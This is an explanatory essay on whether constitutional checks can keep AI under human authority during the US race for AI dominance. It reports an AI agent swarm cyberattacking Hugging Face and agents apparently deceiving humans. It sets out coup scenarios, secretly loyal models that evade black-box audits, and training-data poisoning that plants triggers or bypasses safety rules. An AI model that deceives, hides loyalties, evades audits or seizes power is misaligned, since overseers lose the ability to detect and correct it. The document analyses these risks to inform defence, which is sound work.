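# Whether constitutional democracy can keep AI under human authority during a race for AI dominance

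## What does human authority over AI mean in a constitutional democracy?

In a constitutional democracy, voters choose the people who govern, and a higher law limits what those people may do. In the United States, that law is the Constitution, which divides power among the president, Congress, the courts and the states, and protects certain individual rights against all of them. The people who wrote it had human officials in mind. Artificial intelligence (AI) now does part of those officials' work, and the US government wants it to do much more.

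Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, can work as agents that pursue a goal through many steps with little supervision, and large groups of them can work together. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, called for slower development, AP reported in *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). Amodei cited AI's growing ability to build its own successors and feared that a swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. The timing is a guess, but Sam Altman, who runs the rival company OpenAI, backed the call for a slower pace, and both companies sell frontier models.

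### Obedience, lawfulness and accountability

Human authority over AI means that AI systems do what authorised people direct, and that those people obey the law and answer to the public. All three conditions must be met, and any one can fail while the others hold.

Human authority over AI depends partly on AI systems obeying humans. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, another AI company. According to AP, the attack came amid a series of hacks that suggested AI agents could be working to deceive humans. Something like this can happen even when every official obeys the law and voters are well informed.

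Lawfulness can fail even when an AI agent does what it is told. Suppose an official tells an agent to search thousands of private accounts without a warrant, and it does. An engineer would find nothing wrong with the system, but a human clerk given the same instruction might refuse it or report it. Writing in Lawfare, a legal publication, Cullen O'Keefe, a researcher on law and AI, and a co-author call agents that follow such orders "AI henchmen", and they worry most about henchmen inside government.

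Accountability can fail even when an AI system works as instructed and officials obey the law. An agency might lawfully use AI to choose which travellers to question, and lawfully keep both the system and its error rate secret. If voters and members of Congress have never heard of the policy, voters can't punish or reward officials for it and members can't ask about it.

Human authority over AI in a constitutional democracy requires more than AI systems that obey the people in charge. On September 14, 2026, President Donald Trump dismissed calls for more oversight and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". A capable president might well help keep AI systems in line, but that doesn't settle who makes the president obey the law, or how the public would find out if the president did not.

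### The checks

A constitutional constraint is a legal limit on officials that they cannot remove by themselves. Much of what people call AI regulation does not meet this definition. For example, President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order (a written instruction from the president to federal agencies) on safe and trustworthy AI was not a constitutional constraint, because a president can always cancel a predecessor's order. Donald Trump revoked it on returning to office in January 2025, without needing the agreement of a court or legislature.

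The most basic constraint is the separation of powers, under which Congress makes the laws, the president carries them out, and the courts decide disputes about them. A president can direct agencies, but only within powers that come from the Constitution or a statute. Lawyers disagree about how much control the president has over the executive branch, and the unitary executive theory holds that this control is total.

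Judicial review is the power of courts to set aside laws that conflict with the Constitution and official acts that conflict with the Constitution or a statute. Courts can use this power only when someone who has suffered an injury sues, and a case can take years. A citizen usually can't sue to enforce an executive order itself, because these orders routinely end with a clause stating that they create no right enforceable against the government. The citizen has to find a statute or constitutional provision that the government has violated.

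Congress controls spending, and no money can leave the Treasury without a law that allows it. This applies even to projects the president favours. Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a national programme for scientific AI, by executive order, but Sokhansanj and Arnold (2025) point out in *The Genesis Mission Executive Order* that such an order can create neither funding nor legal authority. The closest thing to a budget they found was $150 million for AI models at the Department of Energy, which Congress had already approved in a separate law and which ran only through September 2026.

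Under federalism, states pass their own laws, but a valid federal law preempts, or overrides, a state law that conflicts with it. In December 2025, Trump signed an order against state AI laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The Brennan Center (2025), a legal institute that opposes the order, argued that a president has no power to preempt state law in this way and that Congress has not delegated any. It described the order as an attempt to intimidate states into giving up their laws. If that is right, the order can work without being legally binding, as long as enough states give up their laws rather than fight.

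Elections let voters remove officials, whether or not those officials broke a law. In the midterm elections of November 2026, the Democrats, the party opposed to Trump, won both chambers of Congress, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Future committee chairs promised to investigate AI companies and the White House's ties to the industry. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), 56% of voters in one exit poll called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote, and voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centers. The poll question combines AI with data centers, which many people oppose because of their electricity bills, so these results don't clearly show who voters think should command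 AI. The new majorities fall well short of the two-thirds in each chamber needed to override a president's veto, though they can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without the president's consent.

Officials may not violate individual rights, even when a majority wants them to. These rights include freedom of speech, freedom from unreasonable searches, and due process, which is the right to a fair procedure before the government takes away someone's life, liberty or property.

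### Whom the Constitution binds

Nearly all of these limits apply only to the government. The Constitution's ban on unreasonable searches stops a federal agent from reading a person's messages without good legal grounds, but only a privacy statute or the contract with the customer might stop an AI company from reading its customers' chats. A few limits, such as the ban on slavery, also cover private persons. The Constitution therefore reaches the companies that build frontier models mostly indirectly, through laws that Congress and the states pass and through the terms on which the government buys.

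The law imposes duties on persons, and AI agents are not legal persons. *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* (O'Keefe 2025) says that telling AIs to follow the law is currently a bit like saying "cows should follow the law", because there is no law yet for them to follow. O'Keefe proposes giving agents legal duties without making them legal persons. Until that happens, every legal check on an AI system has to go through a human or an organisation that a court can hold responsible. This works tolerably well when it is clear who gave the instruction, but much less well when an agent has made many small decisions that nobody requested or reviewed.

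### The AI dominance policy

The US government has had a declared policy of beating its rivals in AI since the first week of Trump's second term. The documents that make up this policy vary widely in legal force.

The founding text is *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, which Trump signed on January 23, 2025 as Executive Order 14179. The order makes it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Trump gave advisers 180 days to write an action plan. They also had to review everything agencies had done under Biden's AI order, and agencies were to suspend, revise or rescind any actions that stood in the way of dominance, where the law allowed. The order imposes no duties on companies. It also names no rival and sets no test for whether the US has achieved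 dominance, so officials cannot tell from it when the race is over.

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), published in July, compares the AI race to the space race and sets out three pillars: faster innovation, more infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. It describes its contents as "policy recommendations", so an agency still needs legal authority to act on them. The plan recommends that agencies with money to spend on AI consider a state's regulatory climate and limit funding where the state's rules might make the money less effective. It also says that Washington should not interfere with states' right to pass "prudent laws" that do not unduly restrict innovation, but it does not explain who decides which laws are prudent.

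America's AI Action Plan acknowledges that technologists "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output", and that this makes advanced AI hard to use where lives are at stake. It proposes government research on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and on methods of control. It also urges the armed forces to adopt AI aggressively, and advises the Pentagon to move tasks to AI permanently, as fast as practicable, once it has automated them successfully. The plan thus treats obedience as a serious engineering problem that slows adoption. It gives much less attention to lawfulness and accountability, and none of the steps it recommends for military adoption involves a check from outside the executive branch.

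On November 24, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14363, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025). The order compares the mission's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. It directs the Secretary of Energy to combine federal supercomputers, scientific datasets and AI agents in a single platform. The secretary had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges and 270 days to try to demonstrate a working version of the platform on one of them, if Congress had provided the money. The order does not take over any private laboratory, and Sokhansanj and Arnold noted that only the Department of Energy receives specific tasks. The secretary must report progress to the president every year, but the order requires no report to Congress.

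The administration followed its December 2025 order on state laws with another on June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The law firm Arnold & Porter cites the June order as an example of the administration's preference for voluntary safety efforts over comprehensive regulation.

On September 29, 2026, Trump ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications, as far as the law permits (Executive Order 14434, printed in full in the Hindustan Times's *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*). The order does not change older regulations or contracts. For now, the new term has the same legal meaning as the old one. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* gives that meaning as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations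 or decisions for objectives that humans define. Trump's science adviser had 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress.

The order does very little else. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) finds that it changes no statute, puts no obligation on private parties and carries no penalty. On the same day, the president and six companies signed a voluntary accord on frontier models. The draft definition could matter more, because a broader or narrower definition would change which products fall under existing laws, but only Congress can enact one. The order leaves open whether the public will see the draft.

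Trump has gone further in public than in the order. In October he wrote that the White House regards people who say "artificial intelligence" as "THE ENEMY". In November he announced that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates listed companies, would make the new term mandatory, The Straits Times reported in *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (2026). The stakes are small, but the episode shows several of the checks on a president. A president's post is not a rule. To bind companies, the commission would probably have to go through a formal rulemaking with an analysis of costs and benefits, and a company could then sue on the ground that the rule compels speech in breach of the First Amendment.

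In *All Hail the Superior Intelligence?* (2026), Steven Cash, a former CIA and Senate lawyer, argues that people may govern an artifact, but that calling AI a superior intelligence places it above them. Trump, he argues, seems to claim a place between the people and the AI as the only person fit to deal with it. The text of the order gives this reading only modest support. It uses "super", whereas Cash's argument relies on "superior", and it describes systems that amplify human ingenuity and keeps a definition in which humans set the objectives. Trump's remark about the strong and smart president supports Cash's reading better.

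### What would count as evidence

The record of what AI systems and officials have done can answer a good part of the question of whether constitutional democracy can keep AI under human authority during such a race. For obedience, tests and incidents show whether systems did what authorised people directed, and whether anyone noticed and stopped them when they did not. For lawfulness, the evidence is what officials did after a court or a statute required them to stop something they believed would help them win. For accountability, it is whether Congress and the public learned of a decision early enough to change it.

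Some of the worst outcomes have never happened, so the evidence on them is indirect, and any check that nobody has yet used against a priority of the AI race is untested. A court ruling that the government can obey without giving anything up is little evidence of what happens when more is at stake. Cases deserve the most weight when obeying the limit meant giving up something that officials thought they needed to stay ahead.

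## Could AI let a few people seize power?

An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of power in which AI does work that once needed many human supporters. No such coup has ever happened, but more obedient AI would not prevent one and could make one easier. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a paper from the AI strategy research institute Forethought by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, makes the fullest case that one could happen, even in an established democracy.

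### Refusal as a check

The argument starts from the fact that nobody rules alone. Even a dictator needs soldiers to use force, officials to carry out decisions and workers to keep the economy going. Any of them can refuse, work slowly or talk to a journalist. The possibility that they will refuse is a check on power even when it isn't written into a constitution, and the written checks depend on it. A court has no army, so if a president ignores its ruling, a lot depends on whether officials go along with the president.

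AI that can do these people's jobs would remove the check. Forethought is describing systems that outperform top human experts at weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence, and robots that can fully replace soldiers. It estimates that by 2030 an AI company could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies of such a system. A ruler has to win and keep the loyalty of human supporters, but whoever trains an AI system can try to train it to be loyal.

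Replacing US soldiers with robots could remove an obstacle to a coup. In episode 46 of AXRP, a podcast on AI risk, Davidson said that American soldiers strongly oppose breaking the law and expect their colleagues to feel the same. A president who wanted their help with a coup would get very little. If robots replaced them, someone would have to decide whom the robots obey, and Davidson thinks current law might allow an army that simply follows the commander in chief. In Davidson's view, the Constitution's design clearly opposes such an army, but its text doesn't mention robot armies, and a line-by-line reading might not rule one out. The unitary executive theory would strengthen the president's claim to control one.

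### Three risk factors

Forethought describes three conditions that would make a coup much easier. One is AI loyal only to an institution's leaders, and this loyalty doesn't have to be secret. For example, the Pentagon might rush to buy robot soldiers as tensions with a rival rise, and the president might insist that they obey the commander in chief. The developers might then train the robots to follow both the law and the president, without settling which comes first when the two conflict. Some of the robots could then carry out illegal orders.

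It is hard to write a rule for which orders military AI systems should obey, because leaders do have legitimate authority and, in a constitutional crisis, the authorities disagree about what the law is. Today's systems follow instructions and leave their human operators to judge whether those instructions are legal, which works only while there are human operators. Forethought wants AI systems that refuse unlawful orders, but expects commanders to be reluctant to trust a machine's legal judgment.

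Another risk factor is that an AI system could have a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve a particular person or group, built into it. Forethought worries most about executives at AI companies. A chief executive who had replaced the company's researchers with obedient AI could order it to make the next generation of models secretly loyal. Those models would pass the loyalty on to their successors, and eventually to the military systems they help design. Inspecting those systems at purchase might be too late, because the loyalty would have entered the company's internal models years earlier.

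The remaining factor is exclusive access to powerful capabilities. Forethought expects the number of leading AI projects to shrink as costs rise, as AI speeds up AI research for whoever is ahead, and perhaps as governments merge projects for security reasons. Access could also narrow within each project. Companies have good reason to restrict a model that is very good at hacking, but a chief executive or head of state may be able to demand an exemption. Rules that keep dangerous models away from terrorists can therefore leave only a handful of people with access to those models.

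These conditions reinforce one another. Openly obedient AI inside a company can do the technical work of planting secret loyalties, and exclusive access leaves outside auditors with weaker tools than the people they audit.

### Routes to power

Plotters could stage a military coup by exploiting a command structure with one person at the top, using weapons secretly designed to obey them, or hacking military systems through a security flaw. Forethought argues that hacking could work on a large scale if AI from a single project had designed most of those systems, because they might share the same flaws.

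A privately built force would bypass the army. Raising an army today takes many people and a long time, so others notice. A company with automated laboratories and factories might build a force quickly, with few people knowing. In Forethought's scenario, the government tries to break up such a company as a monopoly, and the chief executive orders the company's robots to build a swarm of tiny drones for use against senior officials. This route requires more advanced technology than any of the others.

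An elected leader could also dismantle the checks one at a time, which scholars call an executive coup. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but hardly any were in mature democracies, where gradual dismantling has succeeded more often. Davidson's example is Venezuela, a fairly healthy democracy for decades that most observers considered authoritarian by 2020. AI could help such a leader by replacing officials who would otherwise refuse to cooperate or leak information, including in bodies that exist to restrain the executive, such as electoral commissions.

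Davidson told AXRP that he sees arguments both ways on whether presidents or companies are the greater danger. A company starts with control of the AI but has to hide its plan from employees, customers and the military, possibly for years. A president can do nearly everything openly and call it legitimate.

### An illustration, and where it misleads

A calculation with invented numbers shows why it matters how many people a plotter needs. Suppose a coup requires n key people, each of whom independently refuses with probability 5%, and a single refusal stops the coup. The probability that everyone complies is 0.95ⁿ. For 100 people, that is about 0.6%. If AI takes over 95 of the jobs, only five people have to comply, and the probability rises to about 77%, even though each of the five is just as likely to refuse as before. To get back to 0.6%, each of them would have to refuse with a probability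 of about 64%.

Both assumptions are wrong in practice, because one refusal seldom stops a coup and people don't decide independently. In the interview, Davidson relied on *Seizing Power*, by the political scientist Naunihal Singh, which explains military coups as a struggle over expectations. Soldiers don't want to fight their own side, and they want to end up with the winner, so each does what they think the others will do. This is why plotters seize radio stations and announce that they have already won. Some call a meeting of senior commanders and declare that everyone in the room supports the coup, a claim that starts to look true if nobody objects.

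Davidson said that a tenth of the military could win in this way even if most of the rest backed the government, as long as the majority didn't know it was a majority. In the extreme case, where all 100 people read the same signal and act as one, the probability that they all comply is 95%, the same as for five people acting as one. The true figure could be anywhere from 0.6% to 95%, depending on how closely their decisions are linked, so having many people who could refuse is weaker protection than the simple calculation suggests.

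Shared expectations also protect democracies. American officers expect one another to refuse to take part in a coup, so a coup looks hopeless and hardly anyone would join one. AI could disrupt this in two ways. First, copies of one model are likely to make the same decision, so a single design choice could determine whether thousands of them refuse. Second, AI could change what humans believe about each other. In one of Forethought's scenarios, which doesn't require robot soldiers, most officers rely on the same AI adviser, and the plotters hack it to tell them all that the coup already has broad support.

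### Objections and replies

Armies and government agencies automate slowly, and humans will fill most posts for a long time. Forethought accepts that full automation will not happen overnight but thinks partial automation is enough for a coup, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions while other forces stood aside. Davidson told the AXRP podcast that a plotter could win if 10% of military AI systems were loyal to the plotter and the other 90% did nothing in a crisis. Forethought also expects military competition to speed up deployment and officials to dismiss warnings about coups as speculative.

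This reply is only partly convincing because it depends on the remaining forces being passive. That is a reasonable guess about badly designed machines, but less so about human soldiers who can find out what their colleagues think. Davidson also conceded that a real military would have hundreds of AI systems running hundreds of kinds of equipment, with contractors and security staff checking the designs. A company might find it very hard to make all those systems secretly loyal to it. This obstacle matters much less for a president who openly demands loyalty.

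Slow automation does not protect against some of the gradual methods. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares AI systems that enable authoritarian practices under different kinds of government. It found that the systems shared features regardless of regime, including overreliance on automation, centralised mass data and gaps in oversight. These features did not depend on especially accurate or advanced AI, so an elected leader who wants to watch and intimidate opponents doesn't have to wait for further automation.

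A second objection is that rival AI projects will keep one another in check. Forethought replies that having several projects reduces the risk without removing it, since an executive or a senior official could still abuse a strong position. It adds that the number of projects will probably fall, though the number at the top has not fallen so far. In April 2025 Forethought noted that only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever had the top score on a well-known test of scientific reasoning, and in December 2026 the same three companies have the strongest public models.

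Davidson thinks that even two independent companies would bring much of the benefit. Each could examine the other's models for secret loyalties, and the military could let one company's AI steer a robot and the other's shut it down. Dave Banerjee, an AI security researcher, explains why in his 2026 essay *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*. One plotter is unlikely to get into every company, so if one model has a secret loyalty, competing models probably don't share it and can expose it. But Banerjee thinks one company will more likely than not pull far ahead, which would leave nobody able to check its work.

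Competition among AI companies protects much better against a corporate coup than against one led by a president, because the government owns the military robots and decides what software runs on them. A rival company's AI could give Congress excellent advice, but it would have no authority to command soldiers.

The third objection is that anyone who uses AI to seize power may lose control of the AI, and so should be afraid to try. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, argued that an AI that can hide its loyalty to a chief executive from everyone else might also be hiding its own goals from the chief executive. He suggested that someone with a comfortable life would not accept even a 1-in-20 chance of this.

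Davidson was not persuaded, arguing that companies already release models despite some risk of hidden goals, and that training a model to be loyal to its boss need not add much to that risk. The company might also have tests that the model has never learned to cheat. But Davidson accepted part of the objection, because a plotter would probably have to push the AI into the military faster than otherwise, and an executive who feared losing control might hold back. Forethought gives a bleaker answer, that AI with obvious faults would put plotters off, but AI with hidden faults could carry out the coup and later take power from the coup's leader without returning it to voters.

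Forethought argues that the leaders of a coup could stay in power indefinitely by replacing even their closest allies with AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) sets a useful standard for such claims: each step needs its own evidence, and a transfer of authority to AI is not permanent while people still have a realistic way to reverse it. Davidson described a coup in Ghana whose leaders eventually gave up power because so much of society was unhappy with how they governed. They needed other people's cooperation to run the country. A ruler who wanted to govern without that cooperation would have to automate much of the economy as well as the army, which is much harder than carrying out a successful coup.

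### Estimates and tests

When Filan asked for the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States, Davidson said 10% and called the figure "very made up". Davidson reasoned roughly that two unlikely steps, such as an executive deciding to do something egregious and the technical plan working, might each have a 40% chance. Multiplying those gives 16%, not 10%, and Davidson added that the total should perhaps be higher because presidents and companies offer separate routes. The estimate has no end date. It is mostly evidence that someone who has thought hard about the problem considers a coup a serious possibility.

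Surveys don't give a reliable estimate of this risk either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on 272 experts who rated the severity of various AI risks and the likelihood of catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030. One of the risks was "power centralization", but its definition also covers the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, so an expert who worried only about inequality could have rated it highly.

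Secret loyalties are easier to study because researchers can try to build one into a model and then detect it. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, did this with three small, openly available models. They trained each model to favour a particular politician. The model was meant to encourage extreme actions, such as political violence, when a user held extreme views that would help the politician if acted on. Otherwise, it was meant to behave like an ordinary assistant.

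The models showed the loyalty in about 70% of new test conversations of the kind meant to trigger it, and almost never showed it towards a different politician. Lamerton and Roger then tested audits that relied only on conversations with the models. Auditors using five standard techniques found nothing when they didn't know which politician the model favoured, even if they knew what kind of conversation would trigger the loyalty. Auditors who knew the politician's name did somewhat better, exposing the loyalty in 10% to 17% of attempts when they asked the models directly.

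Checking the training data was more promising. Lamerton and Roger mixed the harmful examples into a much larger set of ordinary conversations and had another AI model rate how worrying random samples were. When one conversation in eight was harmful, five of the seven it rated most worrying were harmful. When about one in 32 was harmful, one of the top three was. These numbers are tiny, but a single correct alarm could be enough to start an investigation. However, Forethought's main suspect is a senior insider at the company, who is also the person best placed to hide training data from auditors.

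The models in this experiment are some way from what a coup plotter would need, which is a model that looks for opportunities by itself and can wait for the right time to act. They gave a narrow kind of bad advice in a narrow situation, and did so less reliably when an automated auditor ran the conversation. Lamerton and Roger made only 30 attempts with each technique on each model, and did not examine the models' inner workings, where other researchers have had some success.

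*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report on the security of AI systems, judged that current models lacked the situational awareness, intelligence and agency for this, but might gain them in the near future. The swarm of agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 suggests that models are quickly gaining agency, at least. Simpler tampering already works. The report describes how a security researcher, acting alone, placed text in public code repositories. The text ended up in the training data of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, and let users get around its safety rules. The report also cites an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in models of several sizes.

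A released model has already favoured one person in a way its maker had not disclosed. In July 2025 it emerged that Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended. If so, it was not a true secret loyalty, because nobody had built it in on purpose. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 conference paper, mentions the case, and *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, a summary by the same authors, gives the details.

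The same researchers doubt that any single defence will be enough. Plotters can hide a preference in innocent-looking training data, models can sometimes detect that they are being tested, and an insider can tamper with the monitoring software itself. It is still unclear whether anyone can build the broader, opportunistic kind of loyalty with current methods.

Banerjee is more hopeful about defence than about detection from conversations alone. A plotter will probably have to tell an AI researcher in plain language what to do, so companies can monitor the instructions that humans give. Banerjee also counts only about 25 likely beneficiaries of high concern, mainly senior officials and AI executives, or perhaps 500 to 2,000 with every technical insider included. Auditors could test a model for loyalty to each of them, which would help supply the knowledge that Lamerton and Roger's auditors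 lacked.

The Foundation for American Innovation's commentary *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* warns that every institution now in a position to evaluate frontier models for the US government is part of the executive branch. Those institutions have good reason to check whether a model is loyal to a company or a foreign state, but much less reason to check whether it is loyal to the president. The think tank wants Congress to create an independent evaluator. It also points out that officials might never have to ask for favourable treatment. AI companies depend on the executive branch for contracts and for the export licences that their chip supply relies on, so they have an incentive to work out what it would like and provide it.

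## How could AI enlarge a president's lawful power?

A president may be able to gain power without a coup. The law already gives presidents a great deal of power, and they can't use all of it partly because they lack staff, time and information. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who once worked on national security at the Justice Department, argues in *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025) that AI will remove those practical limits without any change in the law. He describes five ways this could happen. Presidents could prolong emergencies, enforce the law almost totally, spread government messaging on a huge scale, and use secret security systems that act too fast for oversight. They could also control the executive branch itself much more closely.

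Officials have already tried using AI to manage the federal workforce, and the Supreme Court has since strengthened the president's legal control over agencies. The evidence for total enforcement and mass messaging is weaker, because both are mostly projected from narrower American tools and from what China has built.

### Emergencies

Presidents claim some emergency powers directly under Article II, the part of the Constitution that creates the presidency. Abraham Lincoln did so during the Civil War when he blockaded Southern ports and spent money without Congress's authorisation. Other powers come from statutes that a president can activate by declaring an emergency. Courts usually defer to the president in both cases, with some famous exceptions.

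Rozenshtein argues that the main limit on a president's emergency powers has been that emergencies end. AI could change this by helping attackers find weaknesses and automate attacks, so the threat never ends. In Rozenshtein's example, a foreign state uses AI to attack the power grid, banks and water treatment. Within hours, the president has AI monitoring all network traffic and screening financial transactions. The crisis may pass in two days, but the monitoring continues, and each new emergency adds to it.

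Rozenshtein also says more than 40 national emergencies were in force in 2025. Emergencies had therefore stopped being temporary well before AI had much to do with it, which makes this part of the argument weaker than it looks. AI would mainly increase what a president can do during an emergency. For example, monitoring all network traffic was impractical before AI, whatever a president declared.

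### Enforcing every law

American law contains thousands of criminal statutes and millions of regulations, far more than officials can enforce, so prosecutors choose cases and agencies set priorities. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that courts should generally not review an agency's decision not to enforce, partly because agencies have to ration their resources. The Constitution requires the president to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed." As long as nobody could punish every violation, it hardly mattered whether this clause allowed or even required the president to do so.

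Rozenshtein's example is visa overstays. The law generally lets the government deport foreign visitors who stay after their permission runs out. Officials can't pursue them all, so they might start with people who have committed serious crimes and ignore a student who fell ill and missed a flight home. Courts mostly leave that choice alone.

Suppose the president tells the Department of Homeland Security to build one AI system that combines travel records, camera footage, financial transactions and social media posts. The system identifies every visa overstay and generates an enforcement action for each, which immigration officers carry out. Congress hasn't changed immigration law, and the president can defend the program as faithful execution of it. Rozenshtein thinks a president might even claim that full enforcement is now compulsory, because a lack of resources no longer excuses incomplete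 enforcement.

The law would become much harsher in practice. If officials used to act against one visa overstay in 50 (an invented figure) and now act against all of them, the legal penalty stays the same, but the risk of facing it rises fiftyfold. Congress may have accepted a severe penalty because it expected officials to save it for serious cases.

The claim that a president must fully enforce every law looks weak after the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), a case mainly about firing officials. The majority repeated that the executive decides "how aggressively to pursue legal actions". A president may therefore enforce every law fully, or enforce immigration law strictly while going easy on polluters or political friends. Selective enforcement is arguably more dangerous, because a list of everyone's violations lets a president choose whom to punish. The Constitution forbids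 officials from choosing targets because of their race or opinions, but defendants can rarely prove it.

Deporting people also takes more than finding them. Many can demand a hearing, and the government needs officers, detention space and aircraft, which cost money that Congress controls. AI could speed up the hearings too. Rozenshtein told Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor, that it would be easy to build a model to score every asylum application, and that a president could tune it to reject or accept nearly everyone (Goldsmith, in *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*).

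Some of the technology for this exists. Rozenshtein reports that FBI algorithms assess thousands of tip-line calls a day and that Palantir's software links databases across dozens of agencies. But sorting tips falls far short of acting on every violation, and the overstay system remains hypothetical.

### Government speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to suppress other people's speech, but not what the government itself says. Officials may choose monuments and promote their policies, and Rozenshtein finds nothing in the case law that limits how often or how cleverly they may do so. In practice, they were limited by the people and money needed to produce messages, but AI could write a different message for every citizen at almost no cost.

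Rozenshtein imagines a presidential scandal in 2027. As Congress investigates, an AI system tests messages and adjusts them in real time. A parent in Ohio who worries about safety reads that the investigation threatens police funding, and sees fake local crime statistics. A law student next door reads that the investigation is a partisan witch hunt. The White House also persuades social media companies to rank news of the hearings lower in people's feeds.

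That last step might not be lawful. Officials may try to persuade a company, but the Supreme Court held in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that they may not coerce private parties into suppressing speech on the government's behalf.

The evidence comes from China. Documents leaked in August 2025 described a "Smart Propaganda System" by the company GoLaxy, which monitors millions of posts a day and generates personalised replies. Rozenshtein says the Chinese government has used it against protest movements in Hong Kong and to influence elections in Taiwan. So a government can build such a system, but we can only guess how well it would work on Americans, who also hear from opposition politicians and a free press.

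### Secret systems that nobody can explain

Presidents have the most freedom in national security. They command the armed forces and control classified information, and the government can often keep evidence out of court by calling it a state secret. Congress can still cut funding or investigate, but it relies on the executive branch for information.

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, argues that AI creates a "double black box". In *The Double Black Box* (Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja, 2025), a podcast about Deeks's book of the same name, the outer box is the traditional secrecy of national security work. The inner box is the AI, whose decisions even its designers can't fully explain. A member of Congress who gets past the secrecy may find that the officials don't know why the AI did what it did. Faiza Patel, who reviewed the book for Lawfare, noted that security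 agencies are racing to adopt AI in work that is mostly classified.

Rozenshtein adds the problem of speed. In an invented example, a foreign military's AI probes the control systems of the US electrical grid at 3:47 one morning. An American AI system detects the probe within 30 milliseconds and decides in under a second to counterattack, using authority that officials delegated in advance. By 3:50, it has disabled the other country's air defences. An officer learns of this at 3:51, the president learns at breakfast, and congressional leaders find out later that day when CNN reports it.

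The secrecy and opacity are real, but the automated counterattack is a projection. The counterattack is also an odd example of presidential power, since the president played no part in it. Whoever approved the delegation made the important decision, perhaps years earlier. Systems like this would free the executive branch from Congress but also weaken the president's own command.

### Control of the bureaucracy

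The unitary executive theory holds that the president has total control of the executive branch. It is based on the opening words of Article II, which give "the executive Power" to a single president. *A President Unbound*, an essay critical of the theory, traces it to young lawyers in the Reagan administration, including John Roberts, now the chief justice.

In practice, no president can supervise nearly 3 million employees. Harry Truman predicted that Dwight Eisenhower, a general used to obedience, would sit in the Oval Office giving orders and nothing would happen. Civil servants can stall, and they often don't know what the president wants.

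Rozenshtein suggests that a president could gain lawful power by using a model trained on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts. Staff would have to clear their decisions with it. From time to time, the White House would show the president a sample of the model's answers and correct the model where the president disagreed. A president has time to think seriously about perhaps 30 issues, but the model could supply a presidential view on issues such as wetland permits or organic labels.

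Goldsmith doubted that this would work. In September 2025, US forces struck a boat near Venezuela for a second time, and Donald Trump later said he wouldn't have wanted the second strike. Goldsmith asked whether a model could have predicted that. Rozenshtein guessed that Trump would have ordered the strike, but conceded that Trump's preferences are unstable. Goldsmith was also "very skeptical" that the government could build such a system within three to five years.

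Rozenshtein then fell back on a more modest claim, that the model only has to reflect the president's wishes better than the current bureaucracy does, and that even a 10% more powerful executive would matter a lot. It would be easiest to start with routine decisions on benefits, immigration and import fees, which Rozenshtein guesses make up 99% of what the executive branch does by volume. This version is much easier to believe because it needs no breakthrough and agencies could adopt the model one office at a time.

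Jason DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, thinks the bigger change would come from information flowing up to the president. *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model* (DiNapoli, 2026) describes a system in the Oval Office that draws on classified and unclassified data and advises the president directly. Most current restrictions on government AI come from executive orders and agency directives, which don't legally bind the president, though privacy rights and presidential records laws would still apply. DiNapoli warns that a sycophantic model could create an echo chamber at the top of government.

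### The power to fire

When Rozenshtein gave the lecture in October 2025, the Supreme Court had not yet decided how far Congress could protect officials from being fired by the president. *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 case, had allowed Congress to stop presidents from firing members of independent commissions without a good reason, such as neglect of duty. In March 2025, Trump fired two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, saying their service was "inconsistent with" the administration's priorities.

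On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 for Trump and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. Roberts reasoned that the FTC uses executive power when it writes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies, so the president must be able to remove the people who use that power. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now fire members of dozens of similar agencies at will. But Federal Reserve governors kept their protection in *Trump v. Cook*, which the court decided 5 to 4 on the same day, according to Ballotpedia.

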